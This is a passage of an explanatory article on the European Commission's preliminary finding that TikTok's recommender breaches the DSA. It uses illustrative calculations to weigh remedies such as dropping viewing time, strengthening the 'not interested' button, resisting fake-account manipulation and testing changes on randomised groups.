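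The investigation did not cover political extremism. When journalists asked whether rabbit holes could contribute to radicalisation, an official said the Commission had concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian account of POLITICO's reporting. The findings are therefore not evidence for Russell's claim that recommenders push people towards the political extremes.

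TikTok had already described much of the problem in its 2025 risk report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The company acknowledges that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. It rated the wider category of engagement risks medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard is dispersion, which it now uses to avoid runs of videos on themes that may become harmful through repetition. But TikTok doesn't specify in the report how much repetition it allows.

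Isola finds a more serious weakness in the evidence behind the medium rating. TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether it works. The company also measured its user tools by how many people had adopted them, which doesn't show whether the tools had any effect.

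According to the Commission, dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. SCL, a British technology-law society, explains that the Commission thinks the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's express choice to see less of something. For example, suppose a feed adds up the seconds someone spends watching dieting videos and subtracts 60 when they press the button. Watching two more 30-second videos would cancel the press, even if the person watched them with dismay.

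TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok did not specify in its statement which claims it considered wrong. In a post on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still called the breach preliminary. By early December the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA (X, Temu and AliExpress), but not TikTok.

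### Removing viewing time from the score

The Commission's suggested changes include relying more on users' explicit preferences, making controls easier to use and testing the algorithm regularly. The most radical is to stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommending content. The 2021 formula, with invented numbers, can illustrate what this might do. Suppose that a user tends to linger over body-image videos but would rather learn the guitar.

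| Signal | Value | Body-image video | Guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 3% → 0.3 | 6% → 0.6 |
| Comment | 20 | 0.5% → 0.1 | 1% → 0.2 |
| Seconds watched | 0.1 each | 40 → 4.0 | 20 → 2.0 |
| Play | 2 | 90% → 1.8 | 60% → 1.2 |
| Full score | | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Score without seconds | | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Score without seconds or plays | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Removing viewing time narrows the gap, but the body-image video still ranks first because the chance of a play also reflects whether the user will stop to watch. The guitar lesson ranks first only when the platform removes that signal too. A real recommender could have many substitutes for viewing time, such as whether people finish a video, watch it twice or swipe away within two seconds. If TikTok dropped the number of seconds but kept the chance of finishing, it would still reward much the same behaviour.

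"Disabling" viewing time could also mean different things to an engineer. TikTok could set its value in the score to zero, stop training models to predict it, or delete it from the history that other models use. If viewing times stay in that history, a model could use last night's to predict tonight's likes. TikTok might also keep choosing between versions of the feed by total time spent. A version that relied on a close substitute for viewing time would then tend to win the tests, even though viewing time itself was not in its score.

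Without viewing time, comments make up a larger share of the score, and comments helped quarrels and false claims to rise on Facebook. Likes are an explicit preference, but they can also lead users into rabbit holes, because a person with an eating disorder may sincerely like weight-loss videos. The Commission's example of the problem includes liking such videos as well as watching them.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Martin reports that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. A company might comply by adding a survey answer with a tiny weight, so the law would need to specify how much weight other signals must carry.

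### How scarce explicit feedback is

Every video produces some viewing time, whereas only about 2 per cent of people answered Google's satisfaction surveys.

If someone sees ten dieting videos a day that they would rather not see, and presses "not interested" on one in a hundred of them, the system gets an average of one press every ten days, compared with 100 viewing times. There are also too few presses to compare new videos reliably. If viewers reject one video at a rate of 0.2 per cent and another at 0.4 per cent, the first 1,000 showings of each produce an average of two and four presses, and chance could easily reverse that order.

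TikTok could make better use of its "not interested" button. An official said that pressing it should have a real effect and that the platform should not simply return to its old recommendations afterwards, according to *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. Pressing the button could suppress a whole topic for, say, a month, regardless of how long the user watched any further videos on it. This would require a model that can recognise the topic, but not a statistical model of the user's happiness. However, some people will press the button because a voice annoys them, even though they don't mind the topic.

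A lack of feedback doesn't mean that users approve of what they see, because those in most trouble may be the least likely to press anything. TikTok could ask people the next day what they would like to see less of, but they often wouldn't answer that either.

### Whether organised accounts could fake it

The Romanian allegations point to a problem with the November remedy, because rare signals are easier to distort. Suppose 10,000 real people watch a political video for an average of 15 seconds, and a network of 1,000 fake accounts then targets the same video. In the first two rows below, the fake accounts promote the video by watching it for a minute and liking it. In the third, they attack it by pressing "not interested".

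| Signal | Genuine viewers only | With 1,000 fake accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average viewing time | 15 seconds | 19.1 seconds | 1.3 |
| Likes | 3% | 11.8% | 3.9 |
| "Not interested" | 0.2% | 9.3% | 46 |

A recommender that optimised for likes instead of viewing time would be more vulnerable to this network. Surveys are also vulnerable if few real people answer them. If 2 per cent of the genuine viewers responded, they would provide 200 answers, while the fake accounts could provide 1,000.

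The danger comes from using one person's feedback to choose videos for others. If pressing "not interested" changes only that user's feed, a hostile network gains nothing by pressing it, so TikTok could meet that part of the Commission's demand without making manipulation easier. TikTok would need to decide which accounts to trust for signals it shares between users. Ignoring new accounts would not be enough, since some accounts in the Romanian documents were eight years old.

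### The 0.2 per cent who turn personalisation off

One reply to the Commission is that users can already choose a non-personalised feed, but several outlets report that only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users do. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), Világgazdaság and 24 часа all take the figure from an unnamed Commission official who spoke to POLITICO, so they don't independently confirm it. None of the three articles explains whether it counts people who have ever switched or those who use the feed now. If it refers to all 170 million users in the EU, it amounts to 340,000 people.

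Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence that people want a feed based on viewing time. When TikTok announced the option, it said the feed would show popular videos from the user's area and around the world, according to Verdict's *TikTok announces new features to appease EU Digital Services Act*. The guitar student who switches loses the guitar lessons along with the body-image videos. Many people may also not know the setting exists. A fairer test of demand would offer a personalised feed that ignores viewing time, on the same screen as the ordinary one.

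The non-personalised feed also depends on engagement, because videos become popular through other people's views and likes. It protects users from a rabbit hole built on their own history, but a network of fake accounts could still reach them by making a video popular.

### What a test should measure

The Commission wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly. A better test than a before-and-after comparison would be to stop the algorithm from using viewing time as a signal for a random group of users and leave it in place for another. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because exams, holidays and new trends also change what people watch.

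TikTok has withheld safety changes from a control group before. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide, and was among the roughly 10 per cent of users who did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned people to that group at random, it already has data on whether the changes reduced exposure. The case also raises an ethical objection to withholding a safeguard from children for longer than is needed to test whether it works.

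The first thing to measure is the problem that the Commission described, which is how often and for how long people receive one video after another on the same sensitive theme. An overall average could make a substantial improvement for the people most at risk look negligible. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users see one body-image video in every 100 and the other 20 see 60. After a change, the large group sees 1.5 and the small group sees 30. Exposure in the small group has halved, but the overall average has fallen by only about 5 per cent, from 2.18 to 2.07 per 100 videos.

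Researchers should track the effect of pressing "not interested", perhaps after a day, a week and a month, since the Commission says it wears off. They should also check whether people's actual use has moved closer to the amount they want, since total time could stay the same if guitar lessons replace sad videos.

A test on individual users would still miss how creators respond, because they have little reason to change their videos while most of their audience has the old feed. If TikTok removed viewing time from the ranking for everyone, creators might begin to beg for likes or provoke arguments in the comments. To detect this, TikTok could introduce the change in some countries before others, preferably ones that don't share a language, and compare the new videos as well as the recommendations. It could also set up a small network of test accounts in both groups of countries and measure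 how much their likes increase the reach of a harmless video. This would show whether a remedy for rabbit holes had made election manipulation like that in Romania easier.
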